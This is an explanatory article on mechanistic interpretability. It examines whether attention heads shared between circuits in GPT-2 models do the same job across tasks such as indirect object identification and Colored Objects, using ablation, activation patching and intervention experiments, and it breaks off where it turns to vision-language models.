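# Testing whether shared transformer components do the same job in different tasks

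## What it means for a component to do the same job in two tasks

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by studying how its internal parts work. Most of it concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Researchers typically pick one narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and search for the small set of parts that the model needs for it. When they repeat the search for a second task, they often find some of the same parts. For example, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports an overlap of about 78% between the most important attention heads for a task about names and those for a task about colors.

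An overlap of this kind shows where the computation happens in both tasks, but not whether a shared part does the same thing in both. The value of the original finding depends on this. If the part does the same thing, researchers can use what they learn about it from sentences about names to predict what the model will do with colors. If the model handles every task in its own way, a separate explanation for each task would, as Merullo and colleagues point out, leave researchers no better off than having the model itself.

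### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a higher probability. At each position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token at that position. Layer by layer, the model's components read from this vector, compute something and add the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits. "Component" here means any part of the network that researchers treat as a unit.

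*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is a running sum that does no processing of its own, and whatever one component adds remains available to all later components unless another cancels it.

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At each position, a head chooses earlier tokens to read from and writes information from them into the residual stream at the current position. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

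$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which positions the head reads from. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable, so researchers can study them one at a time.

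Training fixes these matrices, so they are the same in every task. A head's job can still vary, because the vector $x_j$ at a word holds more than the word's identity. Earlier components have already added to the vector, and what they add depends on the text.

The other main component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. It passes the residual stream at each position separately through a large set of simple units, called neurons, and adds the result back to the stream.

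Researchers also work with a finer unit, the feature. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the values that the network computes on a given input), and researchers interpret it as representing one property, such as the text being in French. They usually find features with a sparse dictionary method, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. The interpretation of a feature is a hypothesis. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested how well different units matched specific concepts and found that features from the most popular dictionary method did no better than plain neurons.

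A circuit is a subset of components and connections that accounts for a model's behavior on a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most studied circuits, found in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. In the task, a sentence names two people, then repeats one of the names, and the model has to supply the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". The circuit has 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name mover heads from attending to "John". These heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output.

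### Interventions and measures

To measure how well the model does this task, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. In the example, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over their sentences.

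Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average. In the names task, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name is correct. Researchers usually estimate how much the head matters by how far the logit difference falls.

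This estimate is coarse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates why with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". To answer "Rome", a model uses several facts: the text is English, it concerns a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that carries any of these facts damages the answer, so the damage doesn't show which fact the component carries.

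Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another and measures the change. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three runs. The first run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The second processes "The Colosseum is in" and gives the normal answer, "Rome". The third repeats the second but replaces one activation with its stored counterpart from the first. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. What the patch tests therefore depends on the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching in an activation from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model stores the language and might not affect its recall of the landmark.

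Patching a component normally affects everything after it. Path patching restricts the change to the route from one component to chosen later components. Wang and colleagues used it to replace the output of the four S-Inhibition heads only where it enters the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which shows that the four heads affect the answer at least partly by directing the name movers' attention.

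Faithfulness applies to whole circuits. It is the share of the full model's performance that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. For the names circuit the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(\text{circuit})}{F(\text{model})} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested Wang and colleagues' circuit by ablating individual connections instead of whole components, and the median score rose well above 100%. Even a stable score would show only that the circuit is sufficient for the task, not what each component does.

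### The three parts of a role

A component's job has three parts: what the component responds to, what it writes, and what that output does to later components. Researchers can check each part, as they did for the name mover heads. On average, 59% of these heads' attention went to the correct name. To see what the heads write, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through the heads' copying matrices. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Path patching to the logits showed that the heads' output directly raises the correct name's score.

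All three parts are necessary, because components can agree on some and differ on the rest. For example, GPT-2 Small has "negative" name mover heads, which attend to names as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, lowering the score of the name they attend to.

Induction heads differ from their usual role in the third part. On repeated text, these heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. The induction heads in the names circuit also do this on repeated random tokens, but in the names task, later heads use their output as a signal of the first "John"'s position. Wang and colleagues patched in the output of these heads and the related duplicate token heads from sentences with altered position information. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing the names but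 keeping the positions produced less than 8% of that reduction. A researcher who checked only where an induction head attends and whether it can copy would have predicted the wrong effect.

The first and third parts can also change within a single head. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models identical facts under different instructions. The facts that a head responded to changed with the task, and so did the effect of its output on later components.

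With roles defined in this way, two kinds of reuse come apart. Locational reuse means that the same component appears in the circuits of two tasks. Functional reuse means that it has the same role in both. Together with the cases where the components differ, this gives four combinations:

| | Same job in both tasks | Different jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **Same component** | Functional reuse | Locational reuse only |
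| **Different components** | Two implementations of one job | Separate machinery |

Locational reuse is common, but on its own it is weak evidence that a component does the same job in different tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. With one of their two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. The gaps were small mainly because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. A block that the model needs for almost everything will appear in almost every circuit, and removing it will hurt almost every task. When they used single neurons as the unit instead, ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's. How much reuse a study finds therefore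 depends partly on how large its components are.

A head can also sit in the upper right cell because it is polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated roles in different contexts.

The lower left cell illustrates the opposite mistake, inferring different jobs from different components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a single copying task and varied only how common the tokens were. The search program returned circuits that looked specialized for rare or frequent tokens. Yet connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Much of the apparent difference arose because the search had to choose among interchangeable connections. The same tests did detect a difference in small control transformers that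 used different components for two rules. So when the circuits found for two tasks contain different components, a separate test is still needed to tell whether those components do different jobs.

### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. An attention head, *h*, is part of the circuits for two tasks. In the bag task, the prompt is "The bag holds a lemon. Out of the bag comes a" and the model predicts "lemon". In the shelf task, the prompt is "The shelf holds a spoon and a lemon. The fruit on the shelf is a" and the model also predicts "lemon". In both tasks, *h* attends from the last token to "lemon". The measure is the logit of "lemon" minus the logit of "pear", which is 6.0 in the bag task and 5.0 in the shelf task. Ablating *h* lowers this difference by 2.0 in each task.

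Two hypotheses fit these facts. In the first, *h* copies the attended word in both tasks, so it writes "lemon", which raises that word's logit by 2.0. In the second, *h* copies in the bag task, but in the shelf task it writes only that the answer is a fruit. Later heads then attend to the fruit in the prompt, "lemon", and raise its logit by 2.0.

Ablation cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses. Ablating *h* lowers the "lemon" logit by 2.0 in the shelf task, either because *h* no longer copies the word or because the later heads no longer have a category to search for. The other logits don't help, since under both hypotheses "lemon" is the only word whose logit *h* was raising. Repeating the ablation on a thousand more shelf prompts would give the same 2.0 drop each time.

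The researchers can then run the shelf prompt with "pear" in place of "lemon", store the output of *h*, and insert it into the original run. If *h* copies, the inserted output promotes "pear" instead of "lemon". "Lemon" loses 2.0 logits and "pear" gains 2.0, so the logit difference drops from 5.0 to 1.0. If *h* signals a category, the inserted output still means "fruit". The later heads attend to the only fruit in the original prompt, the lemon, so the difference stays at 5.0. In the bag task, *h* copies under both hypotheses, so the equivalent patch reduces the difference from 6.0 to 2.0.

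| Intervention on *h* | Bag task, either hypothesis | Shelf task, if *h* copies | Shelf task, if *h* signals a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ablation | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Output from the "pear" prompt | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

A reading of 5.0 would be somewhat ambiguous, because a patch that failed for a technical reason would also leave the score unchanged. In a better experiment, each hypothesis predicts a visible change. Suppose the inserted output comes from "The shelf holds a pear and a hammer. The tool on the shelf is a", where *h* attends to "hammer". If *h* copies, "hammer" gains 2.0 logits. If *h* signals a category, the later heads select the tool in the original prompt, which is the spoon, so "spoon" gains 2.0. "Lemon" loses 2.0 in either case. If the tool in the second prompt were also a spoon, both hypotheses would predict a gain for "spoon", and the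 patch would be no better than the ablation at distinguishing them.

### The test in general form

The same reasoning applies to any component and any proposed role. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two prompts and $M$ the model. The test is whether

$$M\big(x;\; h \leftarrow h(x')\big) \;\approx\; R(x, x')$$

The left side is the model's output on $x$ with *h* set to the value it has on $x'$. The right side is the output that the role predicts for that change. For a copying head, $R$ takes the normal output on $x$, lowers the score of the word that *h* attends to in $x$, and raises the score of the word that it attends to in $x'$ by the same amount. In the invented case, ablation in each task gives that amount as 2.0, and the patch then tests whether the effect is on the predicted word. Functional reuse requires the two sides to match in both tasks under the same role. A researcher who adjusts the role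 to fit the second task has found only locational reuse.

Patching usually uses two prompts from the same task, but cross-task patching uses prompts from different tasks. If *h* copies in both tasks and later components treat its output the same way, then inserting its output on a bag prompt with "pear" into the shelf prompt with "lemon" should again bring the difference down to 1.0.

Mueller and colleagues use a formal version of this test, in which a small explicit algorithm supplies the predictions. One of their examples is addition. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, and 30 + 47 does not. If certain features in the model hold the carried digit, replacing their values during 17 + 25 with those from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the model and algorithm agree after the change, so the result is a matter of degree. In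 Llama-3.1 8B, with a method that searches for the best-fitting directions, agreement at the best layer reached 65% for the carried digit and 84% for the position of the right option in multiple-choice science questions.

The choice of tasks can mislead as much as the choice of prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports positive effects when a set of heads from a symbolic task was tested on a natural-language task. However, both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads' shared job might have been weighing evidence or only handling the answer. Using tasks with different answer formats would make the second explanation much less likely.

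## Name and color tasks in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They took the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to attention heads in the names task, known as indirect object identification (IOI), and checked whether the heads had the same roles when a model answered questions about colors. GPT-2 Small does poorly on the color questions, so they used GPT-2 Medium, a larger version with 24 layers of 16 heads each. The label 15.14 means head 14 in layer 15.

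### The two tasks

One IOI prompt begins "Then, Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school" and ends "Robert gave a ring to". The correct answer is "Matthew". GPT-2 Medium gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in all 1,000 prompts.

The color task, Colored Objects, is a simplified version of a task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt contains a worked example and then a test question. In one prompt, the worked example lists an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, followed by a question about the textbook's color and the answer. The test part lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", followed by a question about the pencil's color, and ends just before the answer. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors in the test part, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. Random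 guessing among the three would be right 33% of the time.

The two tasks have little vocabulary or grammar in common, but both require the model to detect that a word has occurred before and then copy one word from a short list of candidates. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because of this resemblance, so the experiment can show that two tasks share heads and roles, but not how often two arbitrary tasks do.

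### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium

The researchers found each circuit by using path patching and working backward. They first looked for heads whose output directly affects the logits, then for heads that affect where those heads attend, and then for the sources of that information. The IOI circuit they found has the same main steps as the one in GPT-2 Small.

At the second "Robert", duplicate token heads attend to the first "Robert" and induction heads attend to the token after it. Both signal that the name has occurred before.

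The inhibition heads, which correspond to GPT-2 Small's S-Inhibition heads, are 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 (the paper sometimes gives the last as 13.14). They keep the mover heads, the counterparts of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads, from attending to "Robert". In GPT-2 Small, the inhibition signal has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated them by building prompts in which one part pointed to the wrong name. Both parts affected the name mover heads, and position had the larger effect.

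Most of the mover heads are in layers 14 to 19, and they copy the remaining name, "Matthew".

The negative mover head, 19.1, attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the logit of that name. Patching this head changed the logit difference more than patching any other head. It differs from the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, which also lower the score of the correct name. Its queries depend on mostly different heads from those that direct the ordinary mover heads.

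GPT-2 Medium therefore has two ways to avoid the wrong name. The inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to it, and the negative mover head lowers the name's score directly. This difference matters for interpreting the repair experiment.

### The Colored Objects circuit

For the color task, the researchers patched between prompts that differed only in which of the three objects the question was about. They found a similar sequence of steps, with a different step in the middle.

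| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads, at the second "Robert" | Largely the same heads, at the second "pencil" |
| Directing the mover heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from "Robert" | Content gatherer heads steer them toward "blue" |
| Copying the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Largely the same heads copy "blue" |
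| Lowering a wrong answer | Head 19.1 lowers "Robert" | Head 19.1 has almost no effect |

The content gatherer heads are 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15. They attend from the last token back to the question, mainly to "pencil" and "color", and write information about what the question asks. The mover heads then use this information to find the right color.

To measure the overlap, Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of the patching. This gave 32 heads that belonged to at least one circuit, of which 25 (78%) belonged to both. The other seven are the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, which appear only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherer heads, which appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. The 78% figure depends on the cutoff, and they chose 2% because it was the strictest threshold that still included the heads they had identified for both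 tasks.

Two other tasks share far fewer components with these. In one, the model completes a year so that an event ends after it begins. Three of the 18 components in that circuit also belong to the IOI circuit, and four belong to the Colored Objects circuit. In the other, the model names a country's capital. Four of the 16 components in that circuit, all mover heads, belong to both the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. So two tasks in GPT-2 Medium don't necessarily share many components.

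### Checks on the shared heads

The mover heads have the best evidence for a shared role, since they appear to copy the tokens they attend to in both tasks. In the color task, heads 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5 attend to the three test colors, and the more attention a head gives to a color, the more its output raises that color's logit. The same relationship holds for names in IOI. Patching also confirms that the heads' output directly affects the answer. In the color task, 15.14 contributes 28% of the logit difference and 16.15 contributes 13%.

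The match isn't perfect. Head 18.5 is much more important for names, while 15.14 is the most important for colors. Head 19.15 attends too strongly to "brown" and promotes it even when another color is correct, which causes a large share of the model's errors.

Whether duplicate token and induction heads play the same role in both tasks depends more on how one describes that role. In both tasks, the most important heads at this stage also respond strongly to repetition in random sequences of tokens. But the repeated "Robert" marks a word to avoid, while the repeated "pencil" helps the model find the word to copy. The role is therefore the same if it is only to supply later heads with information about an earlier mention, but different if it includes what those heads do with the information.

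The researchers blocked the content gatherer heads' attention from the last token to the words in the question, and accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing would give. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers gave an accuracy of 49.9%, averaged over three different selections. The drop was therefore specific to the content gatherer heads. Blocking only their attention to "pencil" had the same effect, while blocking their attention to "color" did not reduce accuracy. The model evidently needs these heads to carry the identity of the object, but it can tell from elsewhere in the prompt that the answer should be a color.

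The labels themselves may be unreliable. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an AI agent work out the roles of components in six published circuits, including those for IOI and Colored Objects. The agent sometimes disagreed with the original researchers because the published label was questionable. For example, researchers had labeled a head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

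### Active heads that don't help

The inhibition heads are not part of the Colored Objects circuit, but they are still active in that task. They attend to the answer in the worked example and to the three colors in the test part, which are all plausible words to suppress. But they don't attend more to the wrong test colors than to the right one, so their signal doesn't help the mover heads. When Merullo and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from another prompt, the logit difference improved by 1–3%, which means the heads slightly reduce the model's performance in ordinary runs.

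The negative mover head does even less. It gives most of its attention to the first token of the prompt, which is often a sign that a head is inactive. The color words usually get less than 5%.

The researchers suspected that these four heads could still do their IOI jobs if they attended to the right words. The model had already narrowed its answer to the three test colors but mostly failed to choose among them, which is the problem the inhibition heads solve in IOI.

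### The repair experiment

To test this, Merullo and colleagues set the attention of heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1 by hand. In the pencil prompt, each head would give half its attention to "black" and half to "yellow", the two wrong answers. The rest of the model ran as usual.

Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no mistakes on prompts it had previously answered correctly. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%. The separate gains, 31.9 and 28.5 percentage points, add up to more than the combined gain of 44.1, which suggests that the two changes fix many of the same errors.

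These gains are large, but they are weak evidence that the inhibition heads have the same role in both tasks. The researchers used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend. Once they had marked the two wrong colors, any mechanism that lowers the scores of marked words would leave the right color with the highest score. The negative mover head, 19.1, is one such mechanism. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "blue" a logit of 10.0, "black" 10.6 and "yellow" 9.5, so that it wrongly answers "black". If head 19.1 attends to "black" and "yellow" and lowers each by 1.0, the logits become 10.0, 9.6 and 8.5, and the model answers "blue" without any change in what the mover heads do.

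A similar explanation could account for part of the gain from the inhibition heads. One of them, 12.3, also directly lowers the scores of the words it attends to, so it could suppress the wrong colors without the mover heads. Merullo and colleagues measured this direct effect and found it too small to explain the improvement.

If the inhibition heads work as they do in IOI, forcing them to attend to "black" and "yellow" should make the mover heads attend less to those words and contribute more to the score of "blue". If the gain came only from lowering the wrong colors' scores directly, the mover heads' attention would stay the same.

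The mover heads changed as expected from their IOI role. Their attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The researchers measured the drop in attention to the wrong colors on the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly from the start, so it doesn't merely reflect wrong answers becoming right ones.

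The order of the layers helps identify what changed where the main mover heads attend. A head can affect only later layers, and the main mover heads are in layers 14 to 19. The negative mover head is in layer 19, so it can't have caused the change, but the inhibition heads could have, because they are in layers 12 and 13.

The researchers also ranked all the heads they had not altered by how much they affected the answer before the intervention and, separately, by how much their contribution grew after it. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means identical order. The increase was thus concentrated in the heads that had already been doing the copying.

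Merullo and colleagues report tests on random heads for the blocking experiment but not for the repair, where they would also be a useful control. If forcing random heads from layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colors had the same effect on the mover heads, the repair would be little evidence of anything specific to inhibition heads.

### A role in use and a response that could be evoked

Even with that control, the repair would test only part of the inhibition role. In IOI, an inhibition head picks out the word to avoid and writes a signal about it that changes where the mover heads attend. In the repair, the researchers picked out the wrong colors themselves. The experiment supports the claim that if these heads attended to the wrong colors, the mover heads would avoid those colors. It doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium normally uses inhibition to answer questions about colors, and the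 measurements on unaltered prompts suggest that it doesn't.

The two claims need different tests. If $h$ is an inhibition head, $A_h$ is its attention and $M(x)$ is the model's output on a color prompt $x$, then the tests are

$$\text{response that could be evoked:}\quad M(x;\; A_h \leftarrow A^{\text{wrong colors}}) \;\text{ compared with }\; M(x)$$

$$\text{role in use:}\quad M(x) \;\text{ compared with }\; M(x;\; h \leftarrow \text{uninformative output})$$

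In the first comparison, the researchers add a signal and check whether later heads respond as expected. In the second, they remove the signal the head produces on its own and check whether the model loses the expected effect. The repair gave a clearly positive result on the first comparison. For the second, the closest evidence is the patching result in which replacing the heads' outputs slightly improved the model's performance.

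An evoked response shows that the mover heads can respond to the inhibition signal outside sentences about names. It also shows that the model's difficulty lies in the input to the inhibition heads, since the later steps work once those heads attend to the right words.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads run too early. The content gatherer heads, in layers 11 to 13, identify which object the question is about. Two of the three inhibition heads are in layer 13, so this information may be incomplete when they run. If so, a larger model with similar heads in later layers might use inhibition on this task without any help.

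More generally, an intervention can produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch that changes only a few directions in the activations can make the model behave as if a feature had changed, while working through a pathway that is otherwise dormant. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions produce activations unlike those on ordinary inputs. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others can activate hidden pathways. The repair could have this problem, since the inhibition heads don't normally divide all their attention between two wrong colors.

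Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often interventions succeed by activating pathways that are inactive on ordinary prompts. They added artificial pathways to four language models, designed to stay inactive on every test prompt and become active only when an intervention produced unusual activations. By switching the pathways off, they could tell exactly which successful interventions depended on them. They then developed a way to detect such interventions without switching the pathways off. The method forces later neurons back into the range they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears.

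When Liu and Chen applied this check to unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a larger and newer model, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on one grammar task. The check often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual. Also, none of Liu and Chen's interventions set attention by hand, as the repair did. The results therefore make a hidden route in GPT-2 Medium less likely but do not rule it out. The mover heads changed as they do in ordinary IOI prompts, which is also evidence against a hidden route.

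### The inhibition signal in a list task

Two follow-ups from 2024 examined the IOI heads more closely, both mainly in GPT-2 Small. All three studies are early work on models that are very small by current standards.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, investigated what the inhibition signal consists of. They started from the heads' weights. The matrix that determines what a head writes can be split exactly into 64 simpler pieces:

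$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction of the residual stream, $u_i$, and writes along one direction, $v_i$, with strength $s_i$. (The residual stream is a row vector here.) To estimate how strongly a piece communicates with a later head, the researchers multiplied its matrix, $W_1$, by the matrix that determines where the later head attends, $W_2$, and measured the size of the product relative to the two matrices:

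$$\text{composition score} = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert\, \lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

Scoring whole heads was too noisy to identify the connections that Wang and colleagues had found, but scoring individual pieces showed a clear pattern. The connection from one piece of inhibition head 8.6 to a mover head scored five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's pieces, and the other inhibition heads also had one or two dominant pieces. Most of the inhibition signal therefore travels along a few directions out of the 768 in GPT-2 Small's residual stream.

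The researchers then tested these directions on IOI prompts. They replaced the output of an inhibition head with a vector along its dominant direction and varied the length and sign. The mover head avoided the first name in the sentence with one sign and the second name with the other, regardless of which name was correct, so the direction encodes a position rather than a particular name. Random heads and other components of the inhibition heads didn't have this effect, which gives the IOI result a kind of control that the color repair lacked.

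To address the concern about dormant pathways, Merullo and colleagues patched these directions between IOI prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and made the model predict the other name in 35% of cases. The result isn't conclusive, because Makelov and colleagues had shown that a misleading patch can also have a large effect. Deleting part of the model's weights gives better evidence, because it inserts nothing and so tests whether the model ordinarily uses the deleted part. Deleting a single dominant piece from one inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

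To test whether the signal works outside IOI, the researchers created the Laundry List task. A prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. For example, a prompt could list a cup, a pen and a ball, then say that the ball comes first and the cup second, so the model should name the pen next. A good strategy is to suppress the repeated items, as with the repeated name in IOI.

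The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects without any intervention. In this respect, the result is stronger than the color result, where the researchers had to choose the targets. The heads were also active on ordinary web text, especially in lists, where they attended to earlier items just before the model produced a new one. This fits a more general role of suppressing what has already been mentioned.

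The researchers next controlled the signal by hand. With more than two objects, one direction was not enough to select every item on the list, so they varied three directions at once. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different positions in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented, which may help explain why the model does worse on long lists.

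When the researchers set the signal to the region for the correct answer, accuracy on lists of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight, it rose to about 51%, close to the unaltered model's accuracy on lists of four. As in the color repair, they used the correct answer to choose the signal, so the gain shows what the mover heads can respond to. The evidence that the role is in use comes from the heads' own attention to the repeated objects. A more direct test would be to remove the signal from ordinary Laundry List runs and check whether the mover heads attend to those objects again.

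### Prompts that should break the IOI circuit

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) kept the task the same and changed the prompts. If the IOI circuit works by ruling out any name that occurs twice, it should fail when both names do, so they wrote prompts that repeat both names. The DoubleIO prompts put a short statement such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so each name occurs twice. The TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, so the correct name occurs three times and the wrong one twice.

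Wang and colleagues had already tried similar prompts on the full model. An extra mention of the right name made the model prefer the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of the wrong name did not make performance worse. These results fit the idea that the model suppresses repeated names, although it still usually gave the right answer. Nainani and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit in isolation by ablating everything outside it.

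| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, IOI circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit succeeded on prompts it should have failed on, and it did better than the full model. Most of its heads attended much as they do on ordinary IOI prompts, with their attention to the relevant token typically changing by less than 0.05.

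This happens because of how researchers isolate a circuit. In the original IOI prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes only the paths by which the second "John" reaches the duplicate token heads. When a prompt also repeats "Mary", ablating everything outside the circuit removes the corresponding paths from the second "Mary". The isolated circuit can therefore detect only the repetition that leads to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the wrong name. The full model doesn't work this way. Its inhibition head 8.6, for example, divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

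This also weakens the evidence from the heads' stable attention in the isolated circuit. If the ablation hides the extra "Mary", the heads are in effect processing an ordinary IOI prompt, so it's unsurprising that they behave normally.

The full model provides better evidence. Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same heads at each step. The resulting circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, with 10 more connections for DoubleIO and 20 more for TripleIO. The new connections carry information about the extra mentions of "Mary", which leads the inhibition heads to suppress the right name and makes the model worse at the task. The heads' known roles thus explain the model's lower scores as well as its successes. However, these circuits recover only about 77% of the full model's logit difference, so they don't fully account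 for its behavior.

The order of the names also matters. On DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference was about 2.8 when the right name came first and 1.2 when it came second. The researchers traced this partly to head 2.2, which favors whichever name appears first.

More recent work suggests that the inputs to a set of heads can change even when the set stays the same. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the IOI circuit separately for each prompt in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. For each token that a head attends to, the method splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, then removes the most important ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend to that token.

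The traced circuits fell into distinct groups by prompt format, and heads received different signals in different groups. In GPT-2 Small, the grouping depended strongly on the order of the names, which agrees with Nainani and colleagues' results on DoubleIO prompts. In Pythia-160M, it depended more on small changes in wording. Mohapatra and Bassett also found that the influence of one head on another depends on the prompt. A model can therefore use the same heads for the same final purpose on two prompts, even though a head attends to a word for different reasons in each. This is only partial functional reuse, because a component's role includes what it responds to.

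### Larger versions of GPT-2

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* treats the color experiment and the altered IOI prompts as evidence that circuit reuse can occur, but cautions against assuming that circuits are or aren't reused elsewhere. Preliminary results from Merullo and colleagues on larger versions of GPT-2 support that caution. They listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in IOI, and did the same for Colored Objects. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large, all of them mover heads, and none in GPT-2 XL.

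The researchers then looked at what the important IOI heads in GPT-2 XL did during the color task. Four of them still behaved as mover heads and one as a negative mover head. None was among the ten most important heads for the color task, because other heads, many of them also mover heads, had a larger effect on the answer. Comparing only the lists of important heads for each task would not have shown that these five kept their roles.

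## Different components doing the same job: image questions and box contents

The circuits for names and colors in GPT-2 Medium share most of their heads but differ in a middle step. Two other studies examined the opposite case, in which different components may do the same job, by replacing part of one circuit with the corresponding part of another. One compared questions about images with the same questions about text, and the other compared two ways of stating what is in a box.

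### The same question about an image and a text

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) studies three such models, Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. In each, an image encoder converts the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the text tokens, so the same attention heads and neurons are available for both kinds of input.

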